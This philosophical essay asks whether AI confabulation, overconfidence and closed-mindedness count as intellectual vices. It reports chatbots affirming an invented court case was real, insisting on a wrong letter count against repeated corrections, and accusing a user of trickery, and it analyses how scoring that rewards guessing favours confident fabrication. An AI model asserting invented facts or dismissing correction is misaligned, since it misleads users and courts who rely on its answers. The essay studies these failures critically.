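# Vice epistemology applied to confabulation, overconfidence and closed-mindedness in AI

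## Intellectual vices and the three AI failures in question

Vice epistemology is the philosophical study of intellectual vices such as arrogance, dogmatism and gullibility. It covers what these vices are, what makes them bad, and when a person deserves criticism for them. Philosophers developed it with human beings in mind. People readily use the same terms to describe the mistakes of language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, but it is not obvious that the terms fit.

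In 2023 a New York lawyer wrote a brief that cited *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a court decision that ChatGPT had invented. When he asked the chatbot whether the decision was real, it replied that it "does indeed exist", according to his account, which Judge Castel quotes in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023). Landymore's *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the voice version of ChatGPT told a user that "seventeen" contains three e's (it has four) and repeated the answer after every correction. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 rejected AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's statement that the year was 2025 and accused him of trickery, according to dig.watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

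The three failures are confabulation, overconfidence and closed-mindedness. Confabulation, which most technical papers call "hallucination", is presenting invented content as fact without intending to deceive. Overconfidence is being, or sounding, surer than one's record of being right justifies. Closed-mindedness, in the philosopher Heather Battaly's analysis, is an unwillingness or inability to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options. In Karpathy's conversation, the relevant option was that the date was later than the model assumed. One episode can show more than one of these failures. The chatbot that miscounted the letters sounded far too sure and also accepted none of several corrections.

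These are not teething troubles of the first chatbots. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a public database that lists more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving AI-fabricated material, all since the *Varghese* affair. Most involve people without a lawyer, though not all: *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report from November 2026 about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited a precedent that did not exist, apparently from an AI answer to an internet search. The letter-counting episode is weaker evidence about the newest models. An OpenAI employee explained that the voice product ran on an older model than GPT-6. (The chatbot had told the user that it ran on GPT-6, so that was a second confident error.)

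Journalists often describe such failures in the language of character. Landymore's article calls the chatbot "hellbent on being right", and The Hans India's headline, *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, suggests that the model was too proud. Perhaps this is only a manner of speaking, as when a driver calls a car stubborn. To decide whether it is, we need some knowledge of what a language model is and a fairly exact idea of what a vice is.

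### What a language model is

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are usually words or parts of words. The model writes an answer by choosing a probable token, adding it to the text, and repeating the process. Training a model means adjusting the billions of numbers inside it that these computations depend on.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, engineers run the model over an enormous body of writing and, at each point, adjust its parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model learns grammar, geography and a good deal of law this way, because they help it predict the next token. The writing ends at some date, which for Gemini 3 was in 2024. Karpathy was at first using the model without an internet connection, so its only information about the current year was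 what he told it.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions helpfully. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes the usual recipe. Engineers first train the model on examples of good answers. Human raters then compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second model learns from those choices to predict what raters will prefer. The engineers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers also use automatic rewards, for instance for code that passes its tests. Post-training also gives the model a persona, which is the character it speaks as, typically a helpful and courteous assistant.

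A model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. A user who corrects a chatbot changes the text the model is working from, which may change its next answer but does not change those parameters.

### From virtues of the mind to vices of the mind

Vice epistemology grew out of a movement within epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Kidd (2021), in *A Case for an Historical Vice Epistemology*, dates the modern study of intellectual virtues to the early 1980s, when philosophers were looking for a way around Gettier problems, in which someone has a true belief and good grounds for it but is right by luck, and so does not seem to know. Some of them began to look at the knower instead of the single belief. The central work, Linda Zagzebski's *Virtues of the Mind* (1996), modelled the evaluation of thinkers on virtue ethics and focused on their traits of character.

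Zagzebski also listed thirteen intellectual vices, among them carelessness, rigidity, prejudice, wishful thinking and closed-mindedness. For some time few people did much with it. Kidd credits Battaly with the first systematic work on vice as a subject in its own right, including close analyses of vices that had no everyday name, such as epistemic self-indulgence. The Warwick philosopher Quassim Cassam named the field. In *Vice Epistemology* (2016), he focused on vices of character, which he described as traits that impede effective and responsible inquiry. His book *Vices of the Mind* followed in 2019. *Exploring Epistemic Vices*, a critical review by Beatson, Joly Chock and colleagues (2019), calls it the first book-length treatment of the subject.

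The book widened the 2016 account. Its opening chapter, *The Anatomy of Vice*, defines an epistemic vice as a "blameworthy or otherwise reprehensible character trait, attitude or way of thinking" which systematically stands in the way of gaining, keeping or sharing knowledge. "Systematically" allows for exceptions, so closed-mindedness is still a vice even though it sometimes saves a person from a clever falsehood. Cassam uses "reprehensible" mildly, for anything that deserves at least some criticism. "Sharing" brings in failings that mostly deprive other people of knowledge, such as obscurity or long-windedness. This matters for AI, where the person who ends up without the knowledge is usually the user.

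### Traits, attitudes and ways of thinking

For Cassam, a character trait is a stable disposition to act, think and feel in particular ways, and closed-mindedness is the leading example. Someone who brushes off objections for years, about politics, medicine and family history alike, is closed-minded, while someone who brushes off one objection after a bad night's sleep is not. Beatson and colleagues report that, on Cassam's account, being closed-minded about a single subject is not enough to have the trait.

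Prejudice is an attitude, meaning a posture towards something or someone that involves feeling. Someone forms and maintains a prejudice without proper inquiry into its object. Cassam gives the example of a witness to a crime who, out of prejudice, identifies the wrong person as the culprit. An attitude reveals less about a person than a trait does, because someone can have a prejudice about one thing without being a prejudiced person in general.

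Wishful thinking is a way of thinking in which a person's desires count for more than logic or evidence. Nearly everyone does it occasionally, for example about an exam result or a house sale, and this does not make them wishful thinkers by character.

Of the three kinds of vice, ways of thinking require the least of the thinker, so they seem the easiest to attribute to a machine. In *Vice Epistemology*, Cassam quotes an older list by the philosopher Alvin Goldman that consists entirely of such processes: forming beliefs by guesswork, wishful thinking, and ignoring contrary evidence. Wishful thinking requires wishes, but guesswork and ignoring contrary evidence do not obviously require anything comparable. They are a fair first description of what happened with *Varghese* and with the year 2025. However, Goldman wrote of forming *beliefs* by guesswork, and DeVilling, for one, denies that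 language models have beliefs.

### Rumsfeld and the troop numbers

Vices matter in Cassam's account partly because they explain events. The main example in *The Anatomy of Vice* is the planning of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, as told by the journalist Thomas Ricks. General Eric Shinseki, the Army's Chief of Staff, thought pacifying the country would take at least 300,000 troops. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, insisted on fewer than 40,000. They derided the higher estimate, and Rumsfeld named Shinseki's successor fourteen months before Shinseki was due to retire. When looting broke out in Baghdad, the army had too few troops to stop it.

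Rumsfeld did not know how many troops the job would need, although the answer was available from someone well placed to give it. Ricks's explanation is that Rumsfeld was arrogant and impervious to evidence. A vice explanation like this one accounts for an error by describing the kind of thinker who made it, which is different from listing the thinker's reasons. Cassam's other example is Oliver, an invented character who believes that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job. Oliver can give reasons at length, all of them bad, and his gullibility and misplaced cynicism about genuine experts explain why they seem good to him.

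Cassam considers two rival forms of explanation and concedes a lot to both. One is structural, based on the institutional traditions and pressures of Rumsfeld's position. The other is sub-personal, based on a mechanism inside the thinker, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Cassam gives what looks like a textbook case of this bias: a Senate committee found that American intelligence analysts had accepted reports supporting the idea of Iraqi weapons programmes more readily than reports against it. But neither explanation seems to account for the treatment of Shinseki, since another defence secretary with the same position and the same ordinary human biases might well have listened to the general.

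The example depends on Ricks's history, which Cassam declines to vouch for, but the reasoning holds whatever the truth about Rumsfeld. A vice explanation is worth having when the error belongs to this particular thinker, and neither the job nor the mental machinery people share would have produced it anyway. This test is awkward to apply to language models because their errors can always be explained by their machinery. Any wrong answer from ChatGPT has a sub-personal explanation in terms of numbers and probabilities, even if nobody can yet spell it out. But any arrogant remark of Rumsfeld's presumably has one in terms of neurons, and Cassam does not think this makes the arrogance disappear.

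### Vices and mere defects

Many things obstruct knowledge without being vices. Insomnia, one of Cassam's examples, makes people inattentive, so they learn less, but it is not a condition of the intellect. Forgetfulness is closer to a vice because memory is part of the intellect, but nobody can reasonably criticise a person simply for being forgetful. If someone forgets because they don't care, the criticism is for not caring. A person blind from birth cannot know how things look, but their blindness is not grounds for criticism. The same is true of poor eyesight, which obstructs knowledge to a lesser degree.

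A vice differs from a defect, or competence failure, which is an error due to missing information or ability. A defect harms knowledge but does not reflect on anyone's character. Behaviour alone is often not enough to tell the two apart. Cassam notes that "stupidity" can mean a lack of intelligence, which people cannot help, or foolishness, which counts as a vice because the fool should have known better.

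The AI cases are hard to sort for this reason. Language models generally handle words in chunks, not letter by letter, so a miscount of the letters in "seventeen" looks a lot like poor eyesight. Yet the chatbot in Landymore's account spelled the word out correctly, one letter at a time, and then gave the total as three, which poor eyesight does not explain very well.

Another example is Gemini 3's error about the year. According to dig.watch, the model acknowledged the correct date and apologised once it had access to current information, which suggests that it had lacked information. But The Hans India reports that before that, the model repeatedly dismissed Karpathy's attempts to prove the date, and a lack of information does not by itself explain the dismissals. A user's complaint on Google's developer forum, *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, is weak evidence of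 a defect. Gemini, working as a coding assistant, gave the user broken reference links and treated 2026 as a future year, while the ordinary Gemini chatbot gave the same user several good, current links. This is only one complaint, but a difference in set-up seems to explain it better than a flaw of character does.

### The question about AI

The question is whether each of the three failures is an epistemic vice or a competence failure. Calling a failure a vice means that it regularly obstructs knowledge, that it belongs to something with a character (or at least an attitude or a way of thinking), and that it makes sense to criticise whatever has it. Some philosophers, including Alessandra Tanesini, also require a bad motive, but Cassam does not.

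It is easy to show that confabulation obstructs knowledge. Castel's order lists the harms of fake decisions: they waste the other side's time and money, take up the court's attention, reduce the client's chance of a real argument, and weaken public faith in the legal system. It is much less clear that a vice in the AI explains these harms, because the order contains another good candidate for a vice explanation, the lawyer, who had looked for the full text of *Varghese*, failed to find it, and kept relying on it. Castel found bad faith and "conscious avoidance", and sanctioned two lawyers and their firm. The order treats ChatGPT as a tool, and the court had no need to ask whether that is the right way to treat a system that also affirms that its invented cases are real.

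Few others have asked this question directly. Some work that combines the two subjects focuses on human users. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) adopts the philosophers' list of vices, including gullibility and negligence, and recommends better habits to people who consult the models. DeVilling's preprint deals with the models themselves and traces confident fabrication to training on human ratings. Humphreys's *Human-in-the-feedback-loop*, a talk listed for July 2026 in the programme of the AAP 2026 Conference, the annual meeting of the Australasian Association of Philosophy, asks whether that kind of training could produce epistemic vices in a system that is not an agent. Its main example is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they already think. Beyond such early efforts, answering the question requires combining what philosophers have established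 about vice in people with what engineers have found out about how these errors arise.

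## What makes an intellectual failing a vice

Philosophers broadly agree that closed-mindedness is a vice and poor eyesight is not, but they disagree about why. Some think a failing is a vice because of its effect on knowledge, others because of what the thinker wants. The choice matters for AI because anyone can check how a chatbot's invented court cases affect the people who rely on them, but it is far from clear that a chatbot wants anything.

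### Judging a failing by its effects

Cassam's view, called obstructivism, is that a vice is bad because it obstructs knowledge, whatever the thinker's motives. Dolin (2025), in *Against obstructivism*, compares it with the view of Julia Driver, a philosopher who judges character traits by their actual consequences. Driver considers kindness a virtue because it does more good than harm overall in the world as it is, even if a few unlucky people do mostly harm with it. She likewise treats intellectual vices as traits that systematically produce mostly false beliefs.

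On Cassam's account, a trait can obstruct knowledge without causing false beliefs. To know something, a person must have a true belief, be confident enough in it to act on it, and be justified in holding it. Justification requires both a reliable method of forming the belief and reasonable grounds for holding it. A trait that regularly damages any of these obstructs knowledge. So dogmatists whose dogmas happen to be true still don't know them, because they hold them without good grounds.

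A chatbot can obstruct knowledge without saying anything false. If it guesses at a citation and gets it right, the user has a true belief, but on Cassam's account that belief is not knowledge because it came from a guess. A model that hedges every answer until users stop trusting any of them also obstructs knowledge.

An obstructivist who wanted to know whether confabulation was a vice in some model would therefore start by counting how often, over many ordinary conversations, people come away with less knowledge than they would otherwise have had. That count would not settle the question, because Cassam also requires that a vice deserve criticism, which rules out Alzheimer's disease. Dolin accepts that exclusion but argues that deserving criticism cannot be part of what makes a vice bad, because its badness is the reason people deserve criticism for it. If Dolin is right, obstruction alone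 has to explain why a vice is bad, and two of his objections are meant to show that it can't.

### Galileo and Schmalileo

The philosopher James Montmarquet, whom Cassam quotes, raised an older difficulty. He imagines that an evil demon has secretly arranged the world so that people reach the truth best by being thoroughly closed-minded, lazy and careless. Montmarquet thinks we would not conclude that these traits had been virtues all along.

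Cassam puts two brothers into this world. Galileo is careful and open-minded, while Schmalileo is negligent and ignores evidence against his beliefs. The demon makes Schmalileo's beliefs generally true even when he has strong evidence against them, so he keeps being right and Galileo keeps being wrong. If a vice were a trait that produces false beliefs, Galileo would have the vices. Driver accepts results of this kind. She would call cruelty a virtue in a world where it did mostly good.

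Cassam replies that neither brother knows anything. Schmalileo's beliefs are true but unjustified because negligence sustains them, and his own traits are to blame. Galileo's beliefs are justified, and the demon is to blame for their being false. In 2016 Cassam added that Schmalileo is an irresponsible inquirer whatever the results. He later dropped responsible inquiry from his definition. Dolin suggests he did so because it was hard to define responsible inquiry without circularly appealing to the intellectual virtues.

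The reply looks weaker given Cassam's later, two-part account of justification. Galileo's careful methods are unreliable in the demon's world, so on this account his beliefs also lack one of the two parts of justification, and his carefulness does seem to obstruct knowledge there. But Cassam can still answer that, according to Tanesini's review of *Vices of the Mind*, Cassam's definition covers what obstructs knowledge "in ordinary circumstances", and a world run by a demon is not ordinary.

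That qualification is useful for AI, because engineers can accidentally build a small demon's world. A model acquires its habits under the scoring engineers use in training, and a careless habit may score well there but do harm everywhere else. An obstructivist judges the habit by its effects where people actually use the model.

Even in ordinary circumstances, a prejudice can seem to protect knowledge. The journalist Louis Heren advised colleagues to ask themselves, whenever a politician confided in them, "Why is this lying bastard lying to me?" Cassam thinks this suspicion is a sound rule of thumb, not a prejudice, if long experience of politicians supports it. But a journalist who merely dislikes politicians doesn't know that they are lying even when they are, and he learns nothing from the ones who tell him the truth. Gemini 3's suspicion of Karpathy could be either a sound rule of thumb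 or a prejudice. Users do sometimes try to trick chatbots, so a little wariness may be well founded, but wariness that survives any evidence the user can offer looks more like prejudice.

### Harmless vices and clumsy virtues

Dolin argues that some vices don't obstruct knowledge. His opening example is epistemic self-indulgence, an excessive appetite for things like celebrity gossip and sports trivia. Self-indulgent people may use reliable sources and reason well, and so gain a lot of knowledge. They still deserve criticism if the trivia crowds out attention to their health or relationships. Dolin concedes that Cassam could repair his account by saying that vices obstruct *valuable* knowledge.

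The repair doesn't cover cases where people can't learn what they want to know. Someone waiting for medical results cannot make them come sooner. If he fumes and shouts at the delay, he shows intellectual impatience, and Dolin thinks he deserves a rebuke even though his temper doesn't keep him from learning anything. Dolin also faults a person who stops caring about anything she cannot find out, such as family history that only her late grandparents knew.

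An obstructivist can reply that the impatient man's trait is a vice because of what it does on other days, when he gives up on a hard book or hurries a witness. A trait can systematically obstruct knowledge without doing so every time, and Dolin himself grants that impatience can get in the way. The woman who doesn't care about unknowable things is a harder case, since her indifference might never keep her from knowing anything, though it is also less obvious that she deserves criticism. These cases matter little for AI, because confabulation, overconfidence and closed-mindedness in a chatbot all reach the user and do harm.

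Dolin's other objection, which matters more here, is that a person can have a trait that systematically obstructs knowledge without deserving criticism for it. Someone who grew up among domineering know-it-alls may try so hard to be humble that he abandons beliefs too easily and is slow to form new ones, because any feeling of confidence reminds him of his parents. Someone who has escaped a home where people had to believe what they heard may insist on thinking for herself without having learned how to gather or weigh evidence. Dolin thinks both need patient guidance, and that criticism would be in order only if they kept rejecting it.

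He admits that trying hard is not always an excuse. A surgeon who keeps botching operations deserves criticism even if they sincerely try, because surgeons should already be experts and a botched operation is easy to see. People have much more trouble noticing that they have too few beliefs.

Suppose developers train a model to stop inventing court cases, and the training also makes it refuse to name real ones. The model would resemble the over-humble man, and "timid" would seem a harsh word for it. But he is excused because he is trying, and here the developers are the ones trying. A chatbot that lawyers consult for citations is also closer to the surgeon's position than to the beginner's. So the case supports Dolin's general point that obstruction is not enough for vice, but it doesn't show that the same excuse could apply to an AI system.

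Dolin concludes that a theory of vice should give bad motives a role. He also finds signs that Cassam should agree. In articles from 2023 and 2024, Cassam warns against hastily accusing vaccine-hesitant parents of gullibility and recommends engaging with them to discover their real motives. That advice is puzzling if motives have no bearing on whether someone has a vice. Even so, both articles define vices as traits that systematically obstruct knowledge.

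### What the thinker wants

Motivational accounts usually begin with virtue. A good thinker loves truth or wants knowledge for its own sake, so it is natural to suppose that something is wrong with a bad thinker's motives. Crerar (2018), in *Bad Judgement*, finds two versions of this idea in the literature. Zagzebski leans towards the view that people deserve criticism for lacking the motivation for knowledge. Battaly has proposed that vices include bad motives, such as wanting to believe whatever is easiest or whatever will help one fit in with one's group.

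Tanesini's *Epistemic Vice and Motivation* (2018) argues that vices of character involve a motive to oppose or avoid something epistemically good, and not merely as a means to something else. She thinks this motive explains what is bad about vices, distinguishes one vice from another, and separates vices from incapacity and lack of skill. Her later book, *The Mismeasure of the Self*, grounds vices in people's attitudes towards themselves, including self-satisfaction, narcissistic infatuation and self-abasement. On this account, an arrogant person rejects criticism to protect a flattering view of himself. Simion's *Tanesini on truth and epistemic vice* (2024) objects that the account relies too heavily on the thinker's psychology, and that explaining what is wrong with vices requires something outside the thinker's mind.

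These accounts give very different results when applied to machines. If a vice is the absence of a love of knowledge, that absence presumably counts only in something that could have cared about knowledge, since nobody thinks a pocket calculator has the vice. It is disputed whether a language model could care in this way. Battaly and Tanesini go further and require an actual motive, such as an aversion to correction.

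Tanesini's distinction between the reasons people give for their actions and the motives that explain them would help in looking for such a motive. An arrogant man may sincerely say that he dismissed an objection because it was silly, when he dismissed it because it stung. So a model could have an aversion to correction without reporting one, and such a report would prove little. An investigator would have to show that avoiding correction explains the model's answers better than, say, a lack of information does.

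### Bad thinkers with good motives

Crerar objects to motivational accounts because vicious thinkers have all sorts of motives. Oblomov, the hero of Goncharov's novel, is a nobleman too lazy to get out of bed or even to decide what to think about. Crerar treats him as a counterexample to the claim that every vice involves a bad motive, since he doesn't care whether he is ignorant. Tanesini disagrees. She thinks Oblomov is actively averse to intellectual effort, and that such effort is good in itself, since we admire people for it even when they don't succeed.

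Crerar also describes people who care about the truth. One is the historical Galileo (not Cassam's blameless brother), whose sense of superiority led him to disregard scientists he could have learned from. Another is Dave, an invented politician from a rich family who sincerely wants to know what his policy will do to a marginalised group. He believes only highly educated people who argue dispassionately are worth hearing, so he listens to his advisers and discounts the people the policy will hurt. Crerar thinks both men are closed-minded, though neither lacks a desire for knowledge.

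Tanesini answers by comparing Galileo with an imagined Copernicus who also brushes off critics, but only because he honestly overestimates himself. Copernicus is mistaken, but it would be odd to call him arrogant. If Galileo is arrogant, she thinks the difference is his desire to keep feeling superior by putting others down. This explanation is persuasive for Galileo but less so for Dave, who has no obvious need to put anyone down and has simply picked up a bad idea of who is worth listening to.

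Cassam's argument against motivational accounts resembles Crerar's. Gullible or obtuse inquirers may still want knowledge, and his conspiracy theorist Oliver isn't looking for the easy way out, since he spends much of his spare time on research. Closed-minded people may want to know as well. Cardiff University's *How Closed-Mindedness Obstructs Effective Inquiry* (2017) discusses the psychologist Arie Kruglanski's idea that the core of closed-mindedness is a need for closure, meaning a desire for a firm answer rather than confusion. Good inquirers need some of this desire, or their inquiries would never end, but in closed-minded people it is so strong that they stop listening once they have an answer. The article's example is George W. Bush, who, according to the CIA analyst John Nixon, wanted clear-cut opinions and had little patience with dissent.

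Someone with a strong need for closure is closed-minded partly because they want to know. A philosopher who explains vice by motives could reply that wanting an answer is different from wanting the truth, and Nixon said that Bush valued decisiveness over accuracy. That reply seems fair for Bush, but it doesn't obviously apply to everyone who settles a question too early, because some of them would be appalled to learn they were wrong.

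Crerar keeps bad motives as one route to vice and adds another, bad judgement. He takes the idea from Aristotle, who held that a good person needs both good aims and practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for. For example, two people see a child drifting towards a waterfall. One dives in and swims after the child, and the other runs along the bank to get ahead of the current. Both mean well, but only the runner shows practical wisdom. Someone whose judgement is poor for lack of experience is merely immature. Someone has a vice if they had the capacity and the chance to develop good judgement but instead formed an entrenched habit of noticing the wrong things, as when Galileo notices above all whether a proposal fits his own theories, or Dave notices accents and eloquence.

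This account looks like a better fit for machines than any account based on motives, since researchers can test what a system treats as relevant without first deciding what motives it has. A model that gave more weight to a citation's formatting than to whether the cited case existed would be making something like Dave's mistake. However, Crerar writes about thinkers with aims, beliefs and values, and he would ask whether the system had a real chance to develop better judgement.

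### Mistakes made on purpose

One way to tell whether a criticism concerns someone's competence or their character comes from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. He says that in a skill, someone who errs willingly is preferable to someone who errs unwillingly, while in practical wisdom and the virtues the reverse is true. A teacher who misspells a word on purpose to test the class is still a good speller, but a judge who deliberately gives an unjust ruling is less just than one who gives it by mistake.

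ChatGPT assured a user that *Varghese*, an invented case, was real. If something in the system had registered that the case was invented, the assurance would be evidence of competence but also of bad character, supposing the system has a character. If nothing in the system distinguished *Varghese* from a real case, the failure would be one of competence. Saying that a language model erred on purpose is a strong claim, and a more modest question is whether it had what it needed to answer correctly. If it lacked that, the error is generally a defect, but even if it had it, the error could be a slip rather than a vice.

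*Corrupted* (Matthews, 2023) sets out the philosopher Ernest Sosa's analysis, on which a complete competence requires an underlying ability, a thinker in fit shape to use it, and a suitable situation. A person with good eyes has the ability to see, but is in poor shape to use it when drunk and in the wrong situation under water. Gemini 3 without an internet connection was badly situated to know the date, which is little evidence of how it handles dates in general.

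Matthews also argues that vicious thinkers can be skilled, so proof of skill does not clear anyone of vice. In people, a lasting lack of skill is some evidence of not caring about knowledge, because those who want to know things tend to practise. Matthews reports that the philosopher Jason Baehr finds it psychologically implausible that someone with good motives and good judgement would fail to acquire the skills that go with them. This inference does not carry over to a language model whose parameters stay fixed after training, because such a model could not improve by practice however much it cared, if it cares at all.

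### Three questions to put to a failure

The rival accounts rely on much the same evidence, and answering three questions provides most of it. One, drawn from the comparison of skill with virtue, is whether the system had the information or ability it needed.

Another question is whether the failure recurs across subjects and situations. Obstructivism requires recurrence because the harm must be systematic, and Crerar requires it because bad judgement must be entrenched. How widely a failure must recur is debatable. Matthews doubts that many people have traits that show up in every part of their thinking, and Cassam wrote in 2016 that Oliver might well be gullible about some things and not others. Recurrence alone does little to show that a failure is a vice, because defects such as poor eyesight, or a model's miscounting the letters in every word, can be just as regular.

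Whether a failing counts as a vice depends partly on whether the disposition behind it also explains other failings. Closed-mindedness would explain why someone ignores contrary evidence, misreads opponents and refuses to reopen old questions, whereas a defect usually explains a narrower range of errors. The disposition must also concern how the thinker deals with evidence, because a simple lack of information can explain several errors too. A model with no information about the past year, for example, may get the date, the prime minister and the price of petrol wrong.

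The table sets out which answers each account needs before it allows the word "vice", and how each one treats Oliver.

| Account | Information or ability present? | Failure recurs? | One disposition behind several failures? | Is Oliver's gullibility a vice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstructivism | Yes, otherwise it is a defect | Yes, on a large scale | Only if the vice is a character trait | Yes |
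| Missing or bad motive | Yes | Helpful as evidence | Yes, and it must be a matter of motive | Not if he simply wants the truth |
| Bad judgement | Yes, with a chance to learn | Yes, as a settled habit | Yes, a skewed sense of what matters | Only if he could have learned better |

Oliver makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Cassam imagines that, besides his theory about 11 September, Oliver believes that the moon landing was faked and that officials conspired to cause the AIDS epidemic. All these beliefs come from one disposition, to trust dubious websites and talk radio too much and genuine experts too little. He does not lack information either, since he could read reputable studies of the towers' collapse.

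The disagreement is about Oliver's ability. Cassam thinks Oliver should know better and counts his gullibility as a vice, while allowing that he may be unable to help it. Crerar suspects that Oliver lacks the ability to tell good sources from bad, in which case he has a cognitive limitation and not a vice. On a motivational account, Oliver's sincere wish for the truth would mean he has no vice. But Tanesini describes a similar character, Olivia, who wants to believe only what is true and also, in some sense, wants the conspiracies to be true. If Oliver is like her, his gullibility is a vice on the motivational account.

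One could test whether Crerar is right about Oliver's ability by seeing how Oliver handles another subject. If he easily sees through a dishonest car dealer, he can tell good sources from bad, and something other than inability explains his mistakes about the towers. This check is much easier to run on a language model, because researchers can ask it the same question hundreds of times and change one detail at a time.

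## How confabulation arises: ignorance, misfiring and rewarded guessing

Neurologists used the word "confabulation" long before AI researchers did, to describe how some patients with memory damage fill the gaps with events that never happened. Many of these patients have Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder caused by a severe lack of vitamin B1, often after years of heavy drinking. A man who has spent a month in hospital may answer a question about yesterday with a detailed account of his day at the office. He believes the account and gains nothing by it, so some researchers describe confabulation as "honest lying".

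Memory loss alone does not produce these stories, since many people with severe amnesia simply say they can't remember. Patients who confabulate have usually also lost some of the ability to check what comes to mind and discard what doesn't fit, often through damage to the front of the brain. An explanation therefore has to cover both why the true answer was missing and why the patient didn't discard the false one.

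Philosophers on every side of the debate about vice can explain why confabulation in these patients is a symptom rather than a vice. It regularly obstructs knowledge, but criticising the patient for it would be unfair because the injury took away the ability that a more careful person would use. Cassam doesn't count Alzheimer's disease as a vice for much the same reason. The patient also has no bad motive. On Crerar's account, people are at fault if they could have developed good judgement and didn't, which doesn't describe this man. By contrast, a healthy man who invents the end of an anecdote at dinner has a working check, but he overrides it because he doesn't want to admit he has forgotten the ending.

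A language model's invented answer could be closer to the patient's story or to the dinner guest's, depending on what the model had available when it answered.

### Facts that appear only once

Sometimes a model invents an answer because it lacks the relevant knowledge. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Such variation suggests that the model has no stored answer, and some technical authors reserve the word "confabulation" for answers that vary in this way. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the term for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that contradict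 one another when the question is repeated. That definition excludes invented answers that stay the same every time.

Kalai and colleagues explain such errors by starting from an easier task than writing, which is sorting statements into valid ones and errors. A language model can serve as a sorter because it gives every statement a probability. Call a statement valid if its probability is above a threshold, which they set at one divided by the number of possible errors, and call it an error otherwise. Then test the sorter on a mixture in which half the statements are true and half are errors picked at random. They prove that

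error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

For a single question, V is the number of valid answers and E the number of wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all the statements it rates above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the text it is learning to predict.

Suppose the training text never gives a certain person's date of birth. The model can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364, since 364 dates are wrong, so the sorter rejects every date. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes its error rate one half. Twice a half is 1, and the amount subtracted is small because V is only 2 (the true date and "I don't know") and δ is zero. By the theorem, the model's error rate is therefore above 99%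 if it names a date. A blind guess among 365 dates is wrong 99.7% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many facts are like this. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only ones seen of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is roughly 20%. By the same reasoning, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

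This would happen even if the training text contained no errors. It does depend on the model being calibrated, but pretraining pushes models toward calibration because a miscalibrated model predicts text less well. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would never make a mistake, but it would predict text very badly, because people mostly state dates in writing and seldom say that they don't know them.

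The argument fits birthdays better than it fits *Varghese*. Publications tend to be mentioned many times, so few should appear only once, yet invented references are among the best-known failures of language models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues acknowledge this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) and suggest that neural networks store titles less well than databases do. Similarly, they attribute miscounted letters to models representing text as chunks of words, which makes letters hard to count. The 2025 paper reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and gets the right total, 1.

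The wrong content of the answer is a competence failure, whether the fact was absent or badly stored. But ignorance doesn't explain why the model didn't answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a list of questions and answers, a calculator, and an instruction to say "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) adds that a small model can find it easier to recognize its limits. A model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

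### What a guess is worth

Post-training could teach a model not to fill such gaps with guesses. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to do so because developers judge their models by tests that work like school exams. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model has a 60% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.6 points on average and declining to answer earns 0. Even guessing a random birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so a model always gets a higher expected score by guessing.

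They would change the sums by telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a number between 0 and 1, and by charging t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. With t = 0.75, the charge is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The same 60% guess is now worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model does better to decline. At a confidence of exactly 75%, the guess is worth 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, and it makes no difference which the model does. (The 2025 paper prints the charge for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. The 2026 article has 3.)

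The tests that developers care about mostly don't work this way. Of ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives a little. OpenAI's article shows the effect with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. Measured by accuracy, o4-mini is two points better. If each wrong answer subtracted a point, it would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model would score −4.

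OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Their effect is indirect, because developers keep the data, methods and versions of a model that score well. Guessing is provably the best policy under the usual scoring, but the proof doesn't establish how much of any particular model's guessing results from that scoring.

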